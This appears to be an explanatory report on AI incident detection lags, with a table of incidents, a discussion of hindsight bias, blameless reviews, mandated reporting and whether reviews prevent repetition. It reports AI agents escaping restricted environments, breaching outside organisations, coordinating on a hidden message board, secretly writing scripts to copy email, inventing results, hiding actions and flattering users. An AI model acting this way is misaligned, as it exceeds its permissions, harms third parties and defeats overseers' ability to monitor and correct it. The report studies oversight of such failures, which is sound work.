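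Apollo's six-person team will have four months. OpenAI may remove confidential details from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. More time would have helped the July investigators, but OpenAI still controls much of what Apollo can see.

### Failures that surfaced months later

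Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In August, OpenAI learned that its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June. In September, Google confirmed a case from May. Frenkel and colleagues report that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge.

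OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, since Anthropic made its own disclosure nine days later. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case while investigating the July attack, so it may also have found that case by searching for similar behaviour. The dates are consistent with both explanations but don't prove them. It is even less clear why Google took four months, which could reflect slow detection, careful checking or a delay in telling the public.

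### Detection lags

The table gives the detection lag for the main incidents. Dashes mark details that remain unclear. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Failure | First occurrence | First signal | Recognition | Disclosure | Who noticed first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Before launch | 27 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | OpenAI's testers | 3 days |
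| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | August 2025 | By 4 September 2025 | September 2025 | Users | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | November 2025 | November 2025 | After GPT-5.4 | 2026 | An OpenAI researcher | Months |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting | 4 March | March | By 7 April | April | Users | Up to 34 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | – | By 30 July | 30 July | – | Up to 4 months |
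| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May | About 26 May | 20 July or later | August | An OpenAI team | At least 69 days |
| Google's case | May | – | By September | September | – | Up to 4 months or so |
| Medicare portal | June | – | August | By November | – | About 2 months |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | 9 days |
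| AISI's cyber tests | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | By 26 August | AISI's security software | 3 days |
| Agents on US government sites | Summer | – | By 25 September | 25 September | – | – |
| Escape through DNS | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | September | OpenAI's monitor | About 15 minutes |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website | 20 October | – | – | 16 November | Epoch AI | – |
| Scripts to copy email secretly | Autumn | – | – | 18 November | – | – |

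AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents in the Epoch AI case belonged to another research company, Trajectory Labs. In the email case, an OpenAI agent wrote the scripts but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The length of each lag depends on which event is treated as the start. OpenAI says an agent first tried to break out through Artifactory on 8 May, four days before the first note on the message board. Counting from that attempt would make the lag at least 73 days. If the Hugging Face campaign began with the first recovered action on 9 July, OpenAI took 11 days to recognise it.

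It is clear who first noticed the problem in nine cases, and in four of them it was users or the targets of an attack. A developer that makes it hard for these people to report problems therefore loses one of its best sources of warnings. An affected organisation may also not know whose agents it is dealing with.

### Why these lags are probably too short

Published incidents are a selected sample. They include the failures that someone noticed, investigated and decided to disclose, or that a journalist or prosecutor made public. The table lists 14, but according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands.

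California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing. According to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, Bonta alleges that the company acknowledged at least 80 cases in which its agents exceeded their limits. Inc. Russia reports that most of these cases had not been public before. OpenAI rejects the accusation that it neglected safety and says the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that affects the whole industry.

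The record is also missing recent failures that take a long time to find. Suppose ten failures occur every month from January, and teams recognise half of them within days and the other half after six months. By the end of November, they know about all 55 of the quick cases but only 25 of the slow ones, those from January to May. Quick cases then make up 69% of known failures but only half of all failures.

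The quick recognition of the September escape is therefore weak evidence that detection has improved in general.

### Hindsight bias

Reviewers know how an incident ended, and this affects how they judge people who didn't. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimate the probability of four outcomes. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, compared with 57% among those who had heard that the British won. Knowing the result also changed which facts they considered relevant.

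In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. Reviewers who try to ignore the outcome can therefore make the same mistake. Someone who reads about the alert of 27 June may feel that the message board was the obvious clue and the port sweep a distraction because they know what happened in July.

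Knowing about the harm can also make the same decision look worse. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient was injured. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one but left the treatment the same, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

Asking reviewers for reasons why things could have gone differently can reduce hindsight bias. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) found less of it among neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis before judging how likely each had been. But asking for too many alternatives can increase the bias. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) found more bias among people who had to think of ten ways events could have turned out differently, apparently because they found it so hard that the real outcome came to seem inevitable.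 A review should probably ask for two or three alternatives.

A company could also test the decision on experienced responders who haven't heard about the case. It might give them the evidence available on 27 June, mixed with 20 false alarms, and ask which runs they would stop. If they stopped the June run and few others, the original decision was probably a mistake. If they let it continue, or stopped nearly everything, the warning was less clear than it looks now. Finding such responders may be difficult after months of publicity.

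### Reviews without blame

In a *blameless review*, reviewers assume that people had reasons for what they did and try to find out what they were. For the restart of 7 July, they would ask what information the approvers had and why nobody had told them about the message board, rather than who the approvers were. Software companies adopted the idea partly because engineers who fear punishment are likely to leave out the details that others need.

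Reviews written in blameless language can still show hindsight bias, since a reviewer can write "the team failed to notice" without naming anyone. Blameless language can also protect managers who rejected a warning they understood. A company can investigate misconduct separately from the incident review, so that people who report honest mistakes don't risk punishment through the review.

Employees also judge a company by how it treats people who speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post describing them as central to several safety projects, including the METR and Redwood investigation. The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, others may now hesitate to share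 evidence.

### Sharing incidents and reporting them

A company that reviews only its own failures can learn about each kind only after experiencing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 pooled evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a restricted environment, inventing results or hiding what they had done. After the July attack, METR called on developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or closely check investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data.

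Public databases cover more companies but in less detail. The AI Incident Database collects statements and news reports about the Hugging Face breach in one entry. Someone planning a similar test can find the main accounts there, but can't learn how often developers run such tests without trouble. Rao and colleagues also found that each database uses its own criteria, so adding up their entries wouldn't give a reliable total.

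Governments have begun to require reports to officials.

| Place | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, under a code of practice that they can choose to sign | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
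| New York | Large developers of frontier models, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the detection lag. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, 24 days after the first intrusion.

The definitions also leave out some incidents. California's law mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the EU's duty didn't apply to the unreleased model that led the July attack. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, complained to The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. He supports a federal bill on independent oversight.

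### Do reviews prevent repetition?

The AI cases offer little evidence that reviewing past incidents prevents later ones. OpenAI's repairs to the Artifactory server in early July failed within days. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem didn't prevent the Claude Code problems of 2026, though those had different causes. After its August review, OpenAI didn't prevent the September escape, though it noticed it quickly.

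Studies in other fields give mixed results. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples of people who discussed their performance after a task and found that these debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. But most such debriefs concern a task that people will repeat soon, whereas an AI team may never see the same failure twice.

Hospital reviews are a closer comparison because they investigate rare, serious events. Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 reviews conducted over eight years at one American medical centre. The most common recommendations included more training and reminders about existing policy, which depend on people remembering what to do. Several kinds of accident happened again despite repeated reviews. The study had no comparison group, so the hospital might have had more accidents without the reviews.

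This suggests that AI teams should prefer repairs that don't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI made at least one such repair when it stopped giving agents in new research runs the shared credential that had let them write to the same server. A company could also check that every task can be solved before giving it to an agent, since impossible tasks helped start the July attack.

A short period without incidents is weak evidence of improvement. Suppose a company used to have an escape every four months on average, and the escapes were independent of one another. If nothing had changed, the chance of a year without one would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%. So the company would need a year without an escape before it had good evidence of improvement. That would hold only if it ran as many agents as before and its monitors still caught every escape.
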